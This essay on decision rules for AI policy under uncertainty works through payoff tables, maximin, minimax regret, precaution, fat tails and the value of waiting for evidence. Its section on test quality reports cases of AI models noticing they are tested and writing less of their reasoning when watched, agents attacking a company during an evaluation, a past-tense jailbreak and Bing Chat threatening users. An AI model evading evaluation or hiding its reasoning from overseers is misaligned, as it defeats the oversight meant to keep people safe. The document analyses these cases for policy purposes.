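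Keynes thought that the second court did rough justice by ignoring some of the evidence and treating her as an average finalist with a chance of 12 in 50. The comparison with AI isn't exact, since someone had already wronged her, whereas a regulator acts before any harm. But the cases do show that sensible judges can accept that a chance can't be calculated without concluding that they must treat it as nothing.

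Governments could also ask experts for something other than a single number. Stirling looked at 63 studies of the damage that different energy technologies do to health and the environment. Many gave tiny margins of error or none, but the studies' results differed by orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. An official who read only one study would have been too confident in its result. STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* points out that interested parties then have a strong incentive to choose the assumptions that produce the figure they want.

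Stirling wants experts to present their competing conclusions side by side, with the assumptions behind each, as members of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee do when they disagree. This would meet much of Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for explanation. A minister would see the reasons behind forecasts of 12% and 0.25% and, being accountable to voters, would have to say which reasons were convincing. Civil servants told Stirling that results in this form, from a study of genetically modified crops, would be "absolutely no use" in making policy. But when he eventually showed them to Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, she liked having the alternatives laid out.

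## Rules for deciding when the odds are not trusted

A minister who has read the case for 12% and the case for 0.25% still has to choose a policy. A decision rule is a procedure for choosing among options based on their possible outcomes, with or without probabilities. Economists and statisticians have proposed several, and two people who agree on all the facts can choose different policies because they follow different rules.

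### Three rules and one table

Suppose a government can let developers of advanced AI proceed, require them to pass tests before building each more capable system (staged approval), or ban such systems. Suppose also that AI will be safe by default, safe only with more work than developers would do unprompted, or dangerous however much work they do. The payoffs below are illustrative and are measured against a world without advanced AI, which counts as 0.

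| Option | Safe by default | Safe only with more work | Dangerous regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Staged approval | 70 | 60 | −50 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Staged approval delays the benefits, so it scores 70 where proceeding scores 100, but it leaves time for the extra work. If AI is dangerous regardless, the loss is only 50, assuming the tests reveal the danger before the worst happens.

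*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) divides such a choice into two steps. The first is to discard any dominated option, meaning one that some other option equals or beats in every state and beats in at least one. For example, a well-run approval office would dominate a badly run one that earned 60, 50 and −60. No option in the table is dominated, because each is the best in one of the three states. The second step is to choose among the remaining options, and there is no rule for this that everyone must accept. The paper quotes the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

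The most familiar rule is to maximize expected value. We multiply each payoff by the probability of its state, add up the results for each option, and take the highest total. Let p be the combined probability of the two states in which proceeding is a disaster, and suppose those two are equally likely. Then:

- Proceed: 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p
- Staged approval: 70(1 − p) + 60(p/2) − 50(p/2) = 70 − 65p
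- Ban: 0

Proceeding beats staged approval only if 30 is greater than 1,035p, or p is below about 2.9%. For someone who puts p at 5%, proceeding scores 45 and staged approval about 67. At 25%, the scores are −175 and about 54. These two people's estimates of the danger differ by a factor of five, but both should vote for staged approval.

That agreement doesn't include everyone. A person who puts p at 0.12%, the median forecast among the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's long debate, would let developers proceed. A person who thinks all the danger comes from AI that no amount of work can make safe would prefer a ban once p passes about 58%.

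Under maximin, we choose the option whose worst payoff is best, without using probabilities. The worst payoffs are −1,000 for proceeding, −50 for staged approval and 0 for the ban, so we choose the ban. We would still choose it if safe AI were worth a million instead of 100, because only the worst payoffs matter. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, finds that maximin often leads to choices that are too conservative.

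Leonard Savage also disliked this pessimism, and in 1951 he suggested a different rule, minimax regret, in a review of a book by Abraham Wald, who had studied maximin. The regret of an option in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus the option's payoff. We find each option's largest regret and choose the option for which it is smallest.

| Option | Regret if safe by default | Regret if safe only with more work | Regret if dangerous regardless | Largest regret |
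|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1,060 | 1,000 | 1,060 |
| Staged approval | 30 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Ban | 100 | 60 | 0 | 100 |

Minimax regret picks staged approval. This rule can count a ban as a mistake, because the ban would give up 100 if AI was safe, whereas maximin never counts a missed benefit as a loss. People sometimes confuse the two rules, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), but the rules agree only in special cases, such as when the best available payoff is the same in every state.

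Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the other options is chosen. Suppose someone proposes a crash program that would lose 500 in both of the states where AI can be made safe and gain 200 if AI is dangerous regardless. Its largest regret is 600, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But it raises the best available payoff in the last state to 200, which lifts the largest regret of staged approval to 250 and that of the ban to 200. The rule now picks the ban. Lobbyists could exploit this by proposing options only to change the choice among the others.

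Minimax regret does not always favor the middle course either. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the rule to climate policy, using 100 model structures built from the published literature. The researchers averaged over uncertain numbers within each model but did not assign probabilities to the models themselves. The policy with the smallest maximum regret involved faster cuts in emissions.

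### Changing the numbers

Whether forecasts of 5% and 25% lead to the same decision depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If the loss is 100 instead of 1,000, proceeding is worth 100 − 200p, which beats staged approval whenever p is below about 22%. Someone who forecasts 5% would then want to proceed, but someone who forecasts 25% would not. Forecasts therefore still matter under the expected-value rule, but which differences between them matter depends on what we think is at stake.

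The option a rule selects can also depend on which states are listed. Tyler Cowen argued that a society that holds back on AI gives up help against other existential threats. We can add a fourth state in which lacking AI is a disaster, perhaps because a pandemic arrives that only advanced AI could have stopped. If the payoffs in that state are 0 for proceeding, −200 for staged approval and −1,000 for the ban, the worst payoffs across all four states become −1,000, −200 and −1,000, respectively. Maximin then selects staged approval instead of the ban. Minimax regret still selects staged approval, whose largest regret rises to 200.

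Adding the fourth state changes the maximin choice, however unlikely that state is. It affects the expected-value comparison much less. If the fourth state has a 5% chance, proceeding beats staged approval when p is below about 3.7%, up from 2.9%. Someone who puts p at 5% would have to give the fourth state a chance of nearly 13% before expected value favored letting developers proceed.

The result of a rule that ignores probabilities therefore depends heavily on which states of the world are listed as possible. Dominitz and Manski treat choosing that list as the part of a decision that takes intelligence. The list can be so short that it builds in false certainty, or so inclusive that it ignores what people know. They offer no formula for choosing it, and they say that calling for a "realistic" list doesn't remove the vagueness, because "realistic" is itself vague.

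The table also leaves out the choices of rival governments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states that can each race toward superintelligence or pause, with a 15% chance that an uncontrolled system ends in catastrophe. Each state has a threshold for the damage a catastrophe would do to it, above which pausing is the better response to its rival. If both states put the damage below their thresholds, they race, even if they accept that a race will probably ruin them both. A frontrunner that fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway may pause by itself. The fear of being overtaken does the most harm when the two states are nearly level. By this reasoning, a government could accept every number in the table and still race, because how well it does by pausing depends on what its rival does.

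### Robust decision making

People are unlikely to agree on how probable the different outcomes of advanced AI are, or on how to value them. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use the term deep uncertainty for cases where the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. A policy tuned to a best guess may then fail badly. They propose looking instead for a robust policy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, as judged by people with different values.

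A later summary by Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, sets the method out as four steps:

1. The people making the decision list their goals, their options and what they are unsure of.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions, to see how a proposed plan performs.
3. They search the results for the conditions that the failures have in common.
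4. They compare changes that would protect the plan from those conditions, and decide whether the protection is worth its cost. The revised plan can then go through the same steps again.

A water agency in Southern California had a 25-year plan that did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 scenarios and counted it as failing if costs were at least 20% above the agency's best estimate, which happened in 120 of them. Only a combination of three of the six uncertain factors caused the failures: less rain, a smaller share of it soaking into the ground, and a larger than expected effect of the climate on imported water. Keeping the same first steps but checking supply against demand every five years cut the failures to about 30. The agency added some early investments, which cut them to 25, and won support even from ratepayers who doubted climate change.

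In the second case, Congress had to decide in 2007 whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against losses from terrorist attacks. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office expected the guarantee to cost taxpayers money, but both had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors, including that one, and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about what Congress would pay. The agencies had left out uncertainty about how future politicians would behave because they had no way to express it.

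The same kind of search shows that staged approval looks good mainly because the payoff table puts its loss in the worst state at only 50. Suppose the tests don't work, and a system that is dangerous regardless passes all of them and causes a loss of 1,000. The expected value of staged approval then drops to 70 − 540p. Proceeding is now best if p is below about 5.4%, staged approval is best from there to 13%, and the ban is best above that. The people who say 5% would proceed, those who say 25% would choose the ban, and minimax regret switches to the ban. Anyone who recommends staged approval as a compromise needs to show that the tests would catch a dangerous system, which may be hard if the system can detect that it is being tested.

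People working on AI policy have hardly used the full method. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests generating tens of thousands of scenarios covering events such as a blockade of Taiwan, and says that its author hasn't yet seen anyone do this for AI governance. It compares ordinary planning to preparing for a game of Othello by listing the opponent's most likely moves, a list that becomes useless once the opponent plays something else. It also warns that if several think tanks used the same model, its errors would mislead all of them.

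I expect the model to be the main obstacle. A water agency has rainfall records and fairly good hydrology, but nothing comparable exists for how governments, companies and AI systems would affect each other.

 Counting failures also gives every case the same weight, which is a quiet assumption about how likely the cases are.

Two other RAND papers apply the same idea without the computation. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use AI forecasts to build a range of scenarios to prepare for, rather than plan around single estimates. They add that planning for the inconvenient scenarios often produces tools that are also useful in the easier ones. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and keep as many long-term options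 open as it can. They do not present this as a plan to win the AI race or to slow it.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has a weak and a strong version. Under the weak version, a lack of certainty about a serious harm is no excuse for doing nothing, and few people object to that. Under the strong version, the uncertainty is itself a reason to take protective measures. According to Bullock (2026), the principle usually means, in the AI debate, heavily restricting the most advanced models until developers can adequately prove that they are safe.

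Maximin is the most exact form of the strong version, and the table shows what is wrong with using it everywhere. It chose a ban that gives up 70 or 60 in two of the three states to avoid a loss of 50 in the third. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin is often a bad rule and asks when it is a good one. *‘We simply do not know’*, an article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, sets out his answer, which adapts three conditions from John Rawls:

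- There are no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people choosing care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the shooting is, an extra $50 is a poor reason to risk it.

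Gardiner's conditions don't support a ban on AI, because one of them requires that people care little about the gains they would give up. The experts on the LEAP panel expected rapid progress to add ten years to American life expectancy by 2100, compared with slow progress, and almost everyone cares about a gain like that. The conditions come closer to supporting staged approval over proceeding. Staged approval gives up 30 out of 100 in the best state, which isn't trivial, but it avoids a loss of 1,000 in the others.

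Sunstein thinks the condition is too strict to be useful, because nobody needs a principle to recommend a precaution that sacrifices almost nothing. In his own version for catastrophes, we consider how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much we lose by guarding against it. We can often estimate both without probabilities. Applied to the table, his version supports staged approval over proceeding, but not the ban over staged approval.

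Sunstein also defends maximin against economists who say that it makes sense only for people with an infinite dislike of risk, who would give up any fortune to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of ruin. He replies that this objection assumes the chance is known, while maximin is meant for cases where it isn't. He concedes that the objection has force if we know the chance lies between, say, 0.02% and 0.05%. Others argue that every choice reveals a probability. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors choose to act around cars and strangers, but this doesn't show that the dogs know the odds.

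The objection he finds strongest is that complete ignorance of the odds is rare, since a regulator can at least give a range for most hazards. He treats AI as a possible exception, and asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% for a horrific harm within 50 years. But a person who can't choose among those four figures still accepts that the chance is above 2.9%, which is enough to rule out proceeding in the first version of the table.

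Maximin also works badly when a society faces several dangers at once. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 lesser hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it spends heavily on the first catastrophe, it may have nothing left for the hazards that are almost certain to occur. Perhaps for this reason, Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but allowed exceptions, including cases where no probabilities are available.

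### Does precaution forbid everything?

A well-known objection to the strong principle is that it forbids every option, including the precautions. In the table with four states, proceeding could lose 1,000, staged approval 200 and the ban 1,000. A rule against any option that might lose 100 or more would forbid all three, but the government has to choose one, since doing nothing means letting developers proceed.

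One reply is to replace the crude rule, which forbids harms, with one that compares them. Maximin compares the worst cases, and it picks staged approval because a loss of 200 is better than a loss of 1,000. The comparison has to count the dangers of caution as well as those of AI. Someone who lists every way AI could kill people but leaves out the people it might have cured is applying the principle to only one side.

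Another reply is to limit the list to realistic dangers. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, says scholars on all sides agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm. This limit is sensible and rules out the alien invasion, but it is hard to say what makes a danger realistic without saying something about how likely it is. Cowen and Hinton could both accept the principle and still disagree about whether the fourth state belongs in the table. That disagreement would be close to the argument about odds that the principle was supposed to avoid.

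*There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, gives up on a single principle.

 

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle fits our intuitions less well than a handful of different practices from navigation, which nobody can rank from weak to strong.

The possibility of outcomes that nobody has foreseen can also justify precaution. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses an argument by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin about a regulator who must choose between a well-understood option and one that could bring surprises. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of only the known risks will understate the second option's risks. It is very uncertain whether this condition holds for AI, since the printing press led to both good and bad surprises.

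Legal writers have applied these arguments to AI and reached firmer conclusions. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that maximin, which selects the policy with the best worst case, is the right rule for a technology with uncertain effects and a real chance of catastrophe, and that it supports meaningful regulation now over waiting. He regards SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, as a small step in the right direction. But if caution cannot itself lead to disaster, maximin favors a ban over such requirements. To justify stopping at regulation, he has to count the benefits a ban would forgo, as Sunstein does.

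*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the alarm among leading AI experts meets the threshold for precaution in international law, citing the 1992 Rio Declaration's call for precaution against "threats of serious or irreversible damage". It compares the experts' position to that of the small island states that invoked the principle in climate negotiations in the 1990s, when the science was less settled than it is now. The comparison supports precaution, but it was chosen with hindsight. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for precaution too, but Sunstein now says that example looks badly out of date.

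Howell (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, arguing that rules based on managing known risks can't prevent harms that nobody can know in advance. On this view, some harm is inevitable while society learns, and rules should be specific to particular uses of AI. This is reasonable advice for harms that a society can survive and learn from, but it doesn't help with the outcome scored −1,000 in the table.

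### Weitzman's fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman showed that expected value doesn't always avoid the excesses of maximin, because it can still give unlikely disasters a lot of weight. His argument concerns how fast probabilities shrink as outcomes get worse in the tail of a distribution, the part that covers extreme outcomes.

Suppose a loss of 1 has a 10% chance, and each tenfold increase in the loss makes it one-twentieth as likely. The losses contribute 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on to the expected loss, which adds up to 0.2. Ignoring the most extreme cases would barely change the total. Now suppose each tenfold increase makes the loss one-fifth as likely. The contributions grow from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on, so the total has no limit, and nearly all of it comes from disasters that almost certainly won't happen. A tail is fat, in Weitzman's sense, if its probabilities shrink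 more slowly than exponentially.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that uncertainty about a probability distribution gives it fatter tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are more probable than they would be if its parameters were known. We learn a distribution's shape from experience, which includes few extreme events or none, so even someone who updates perfectly on the evidence will stay unsure about the tails. Weitzman used 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, plus a rough allowance for gases released by thawing soils, to estimate a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain", but argued that a cost-benefit analysis of climate policy could depend mostly on such numbers, which the analyses of the time left out.

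Under a common assumption about how people value consumption, the expected harm in Weitzman's model is infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. To get a usable answer, he put a limit on how bad the end of civilization could be, similar to the value that governments put on a human life when they assess safety rules. The answer then depends heavily on that limit, and nobody knows where to set it.

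William Nordhaus, whose own models had favored more gradual climate policy, replied that the theorem needs special assumptions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simple version. Let α measure how strongly people dislike risk, and let the probability of very low consumption c shrink in proportion to c raised to the power k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. For α above 1, the expected harm is finite only if:

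k + 2 − α > 0

The left side is 1 when α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, so the harm is finite. It is −0.5 when α = 3.5 and k = 1, so the harm is infinite. The result therefore requires both a fat tail and people for whom the misery of losing everything has no limit.

Nordhaus thinks that such people would behave absurdly. For example, they would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 1 in a number written as 10 followed by a million zeros.

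Societies accept a tiny chance of ruin when removing it would be extremely expensive. He adds that the theorem doesn't account for policies. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect how much we spend. He also found that evidence from ancient climates limits how sensitive the climate can be, and that the distribution of past collapses in consumption doesn't have fat enough tails for the theorem to apply.

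Nordhaus accepts that tails can change the best policy, but he distinguishes these from tails that leave no best policy at all. His example is deciding how far from an earthquake fault to build. A best policy exists if planning for ever rarer earthquakes raises the safe distance from 100 meters to 150 and no further, but not if the distance keeps growing. He found no proven case of the second kind. Weitzman (2011) told his critics that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics, and the ideas seem the right part to keep.

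Some of Nordhaus's replies don't apply to AI. There is no record of AI from the distant past that could put an upper limit on the danger, and economic history provides little evidence about a loss of human control. But his point about policy still applies. A risk of catastrophe justifies spending money only on measures that would make catastrophe less likely, and a licensing test that dangerous systems can easily pass would not do that.

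### Tiny chances of enormous harm

The payoff table has a milder form of the asteroid problem. If a catastrophe costs C, proceeding beats staged approval only when

p < 30 / (C + 35)

With C at 1,000, this gives the familiar limit of 2.9%. At 10,000 the limit is 0.3%, and at a million it is 0.003%. Anyone who counts all the people who might ever live can make C as large as they like, and then almost any chance of extinction is enough to justify stopping AI. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets Blaise Pascal's wallet just by promising a large enough reward. In *Rules for Robots*, a paper on AI governance for a free-market think tank, Broughel tells policymakers to avoid such reasoning.

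The warning about Pascal's mugging applies to some arguments about AI but not to most of them. The mugger relies on a probability so small that nobody would otherwise take it seriously. A chance of 5% or 10% is larger than the chance that a typical house will burn down this year, and people insure their houses against fire. Whether the chance really is 5% is a separate dispute, and calling the argument a mugging doesn't settle it.

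Tiny probabilities have a further problem because they occur on both sides. Suppose we could also lose everything by lacking AI, and the losses in the fourth state grow in proportion to C. Once C is huge, the choice between proceeding and staged approval depends only on whether p is less than a fifth of the chance that we will desperately need AI. If both probabilities are guesses of around one in a billion, nobody can tell whether it is. Enormous stakes then make the choice depend on a ratio we know nothing about, rather than forcing us to be cautious.

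Economists can use moderate probabilities to justify action without assuming astronomical stakes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from what people pay to avoid ordinary risks of death. At about $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's income per head. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, if the spending works. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile even if it places no value on future generations.

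*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. A planner with a realistic dislike of risk would give up a great deal to avoid it. This result can reverse only if well-being can rise without limit, because a good enough future can then outweigh extinction. The asteroid problem is similar, but involves a limitless loss instead of a limitless gain. Even if well-being has no limit, the planner would spend heavily on making AI safer, and the paper concludes that the world spends alarmingly little on this. Both results support safety research more directly than they support a ban, since research reduces the risk without giving up the growth.

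Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach a similar view about catastrophes in general. They object to basing policy on the vast number of future people, because doing so would also justify extreme sacrifices that a democratic government can't impose on people alive today. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

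Another possible rule is to ignore any risk below a certain cutoff. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which concerns the possible dangers of physics experiments, considers a limit far below one in a quadrillion a year. With eight billion people alive, a risk of one in a quadrillion a year would mean an expected loss of one life in about 125,000 years. According to the paper, so strict a limit may be excessive given the benefits of the experiments, but benefits can only make a risk worth taking, never negligible. No AI forecaster, including the least worried superforecasters, has given a median estimate near such a limit, so people would still have to weigh the downsides of caution against those of going ahead.

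## Acting now or waiting for evidence

A government can often put off a decision about AI until it knows more, though the payoff tables treat the decision as made once, today. Waiting matters most before an irreversible step. For example, if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and there is no way to recall the copies.

### What waiting is worth

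The economics of waiting goes back to two papers about damage to nature. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who decide by comparing the estimated average values of the road and the forests take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk. Planners who keep the forests can still build the road if nobody turns out to want the forests, but those who cut them down can't undo it if people turn out to treasure them. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, also found that uncertainty calls for extra caution about projects that do permanent damage.

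Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until we know more. The OECD uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if people are uncertain and can learn something while they wait.

Suppose a company has built an AI system that it can't withdraw once it deploys it. Deployment is worth 100 if the system is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 5%. Deploying now is worth, on average:

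0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

Someone who looked only at this average would deploy. But suppose the company can also wait, at a cost of 10, and run a test. The test never raises a false alarm, and it catches a share s of dangerous systems, which the company then shelves. Waiting is worth:

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × (1 − s) × 1,000 − 10 = 35 + 50s

This exceeds 45 only if s is above 0.2. With a perfect test, waiting is worth 85, nearly twice as much as deploying now. With a test that catches nothing, it is worth 35, because the company loses 10 by waiting and then deploys the same system with the same 5% chance of disaster. The value of waiting therefore depends on how much the company learns from the test.

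False alarms raise the bar. If the test also condemns a tenth of safe systems, it has to catch more than 39% of the dangerous ones. The bar also depends on how likely danger was to begin with:

| Chance of danger | Best choice without a test | Share of dangerous systems the test must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Deploy | 100%, just to break even |
| 2% | Deploy | More than 50% |
| 5% | Deploy | More than 20% |
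| 10% | Never deploy | More than 20% |
| 25% | Never deploy | More than 74% |

An optimist who puts the risk at 1% has almost nothing to gain from a test. A pessimist who puts it at 25% would shelve the system without a test, and would deploy it only if it passed a very good one. People at 2% and 25% would make opposite decisions today, but a good enough test could change either decision, so both have a reason to pay for better tests.

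The 1974 results are strongest for all-or-nothing choices like this one. For choices of degree, such as how fast to give more people access to a model, expecting to learn more isn't always a reason to hold back.

### How good the tests are

Nobody knows what s is for real AI systems. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the fullest survey of the evidence, describes an "evaluation gap" in which tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models' error rate, which included mistakes such as unsafe medical advice, rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but they scored about as well as before on standard tests. Other researchers got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

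Models can also now tell a test from real use more often. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes safety tests of OpenAI's Astra model, which recognized about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it somebody was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it.

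A recognition rate of one half doesn't mean that s is one half. Testers would soon catch a dangerous system that misbehaved whenever it failed to recognize a test, since its chance of recognizing five unrelated tests in a row is only about 3%. But the tests we most need, such as one that offers a chance to seize control of a data center, are probably the hardest to make realistic. A model could fail to recognize all the routine tests and still recognize the few that matter. Researchers can estimate s by building models with hidden faults and counting how many a test finds, but accidental faults may be harder to find than deliberate ones.

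In the Astra episode, OpenAI may have had other grounds for thinking the release acceptable despite an inconclusive result. But if a company would deploy after either a pass or an inconclusive result, only a clear failure can change its decision, and a test that rarely produces one is worth little.

Testing can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, before anyone had decided to deploy them. A system that causes damage during a test must be counted as one the test failed to catch.

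### When waiting is hard to undo

The same reasoning can favor waiting before making rules. The OECD points out that policy costs can be irreversible too, as when a company buys equipment that has only one use. Suppose a rule on AI would cost 20 if AI is safe and prevent a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous, and that no later government could repeal it. With a 5% chance of danger, the rule is worth:

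0.05 × 1,000 − 0.95 × 20 = 31

Now suppose the government could wait a year and then know for certain whether AI is dangerous. It would adopt the rule only if needed, which saves the 19 that the rule costs on average when AI is safe. But the disaster might come first. If h is the share of the danger that falls within that year, waiting is worth 50 × (1 − h), which is more than the 31 from acting now as long as h is below 38%. A legislator who thinks the danger is mostly years away and research moves quickly can therefore use Henry's argument to postpone a law. The weak point is the assumption of certainty within a year, because a government that learns nothing in that time has only left people unprotected for longer.

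Delaying AI also harms people who can't wait for new treatments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The LEAP experts expected far fewer deaths from infectious disease with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. Rodriguez replies that a halt to more powerful models would leave today's models in use, and that people have barely begun to apply them to science and medicine. Applying them more widely would reduce the harm from delay, but it wouldn't help patients whose cures depend on more powerful models.

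And rivals may not wait. Rodriguez explains that every week a company holds back, competitors can win its customers, investors and best researchers. The example shows how this can undo a sensible delay. Suppose the company's test catches 60% of dangerous systems, so that waiting is worth 65. If a rival deploys an equally risky system first and takes the whole market, the company earns nothing and still suffers from any disaster, which is worth −50 on average. With a chance q that this happens, waiting is worth:

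65 × (1 − q) − 50 × q = 65 − 115q

Once q passes about 17%, the company is better off deploying now. For the world as a whole, though, the rival's system is the same gamble, worth 45, so one company's waiting does no harm and may do good. Every company can therefore sincerely want a slowdown while none starts one. This is a reason to seek a rule or agreement that binds them all, rather than to give up on waiting. The case for waiting is weaker for a government that cares which country gets the system first, because it is in the same position as the company.

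### Too early or too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. When cars were rare, a city could easily have kept them off most streets, but few people foresaw smog, sprawl or the number of road deaths. Once people knew about these harms, millions of them lived in houses they could reach only by car.

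AI could pass from the first stage to the second faster than cars did. A handful of models already underlie services in healthcare, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues point out that fixing a model after release disrupts the businesses that depend on it. The best systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years.

Early rules can become outdated just as fast. Some governments decided which models needed oversight by how much computation was used to train them. Developers then found that they could make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, and a threshold based on training doesn't include that computation.

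Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for a closely related problem. AI's abilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects comes in slowly. If policymakers act early, they may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may harm people in the meantime. Unlike Collingridge's dilemma, which is about losing the power to act, this one would remain even for a government that could intervene at any time.

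Employment is a mild example. Economists are still unsure whether AI caused the fall in jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to it. An official who waits for them to agree may let several years of graduates miss the start of their careers. One who acts now might pay for retraining that doesn't work, since studies of retraining have had mixed results. A society can survive either mistake and study it afterward, which may not be true of losing control of advanced AI.

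Officials can do more than choose how long to wait for evidence, because much of it already exists inside AI companies. Developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how their internal tests went, and they keep a good deal of this private. A government that asks for this information may learn in two months most of what it would learn by waiting two years.

### How much evidence to ask for

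In 2024 seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They wanted researchers to list the ways AI could do harm and measure how much it adds to each danger beyond what people could already do without it. Researchers and officials would then list possible policies and, to tie rules to evidence, draw up a blueprint of which ones suit which conditions.

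Politicians made similar arguments against SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that policy must rest on empirical evidence. This argument has some merit, because restricting a chatbot makes nobody safer if it only repeats what is in any university library, and a rule aimed at the wrong danger can last for decades.

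Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that requiring strong evidence before regulating favors inaction, because the evidence on AI is skewed. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they know more about a model's openly offensive remarks than about its subtler biases. And much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they have funded.

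Evidence is scarcest for harms that haven't happened yet. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before breaking apart on its tenth launch in 1986. Those nine successes were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight would survive nine flights about 39% of the time. A few years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence that the next system will be safe, especially if it is more capable than any before it.

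Casper and colleagues also compare the calls for evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". They complain that five of the seventeen authors on Bommasani's article, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had company ties that the article left out. The article was later updated with a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

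Readers should have been told about those ties, but the tobacco comparison proves little. It shows that people can misuse requests for evidence, and it relies on cases where the danger turned out to be real. An equally selective critic could list scares that proved unfounded. Whether the evidence for a particular danger from AI is good enough doesn't depend on who asks for more.

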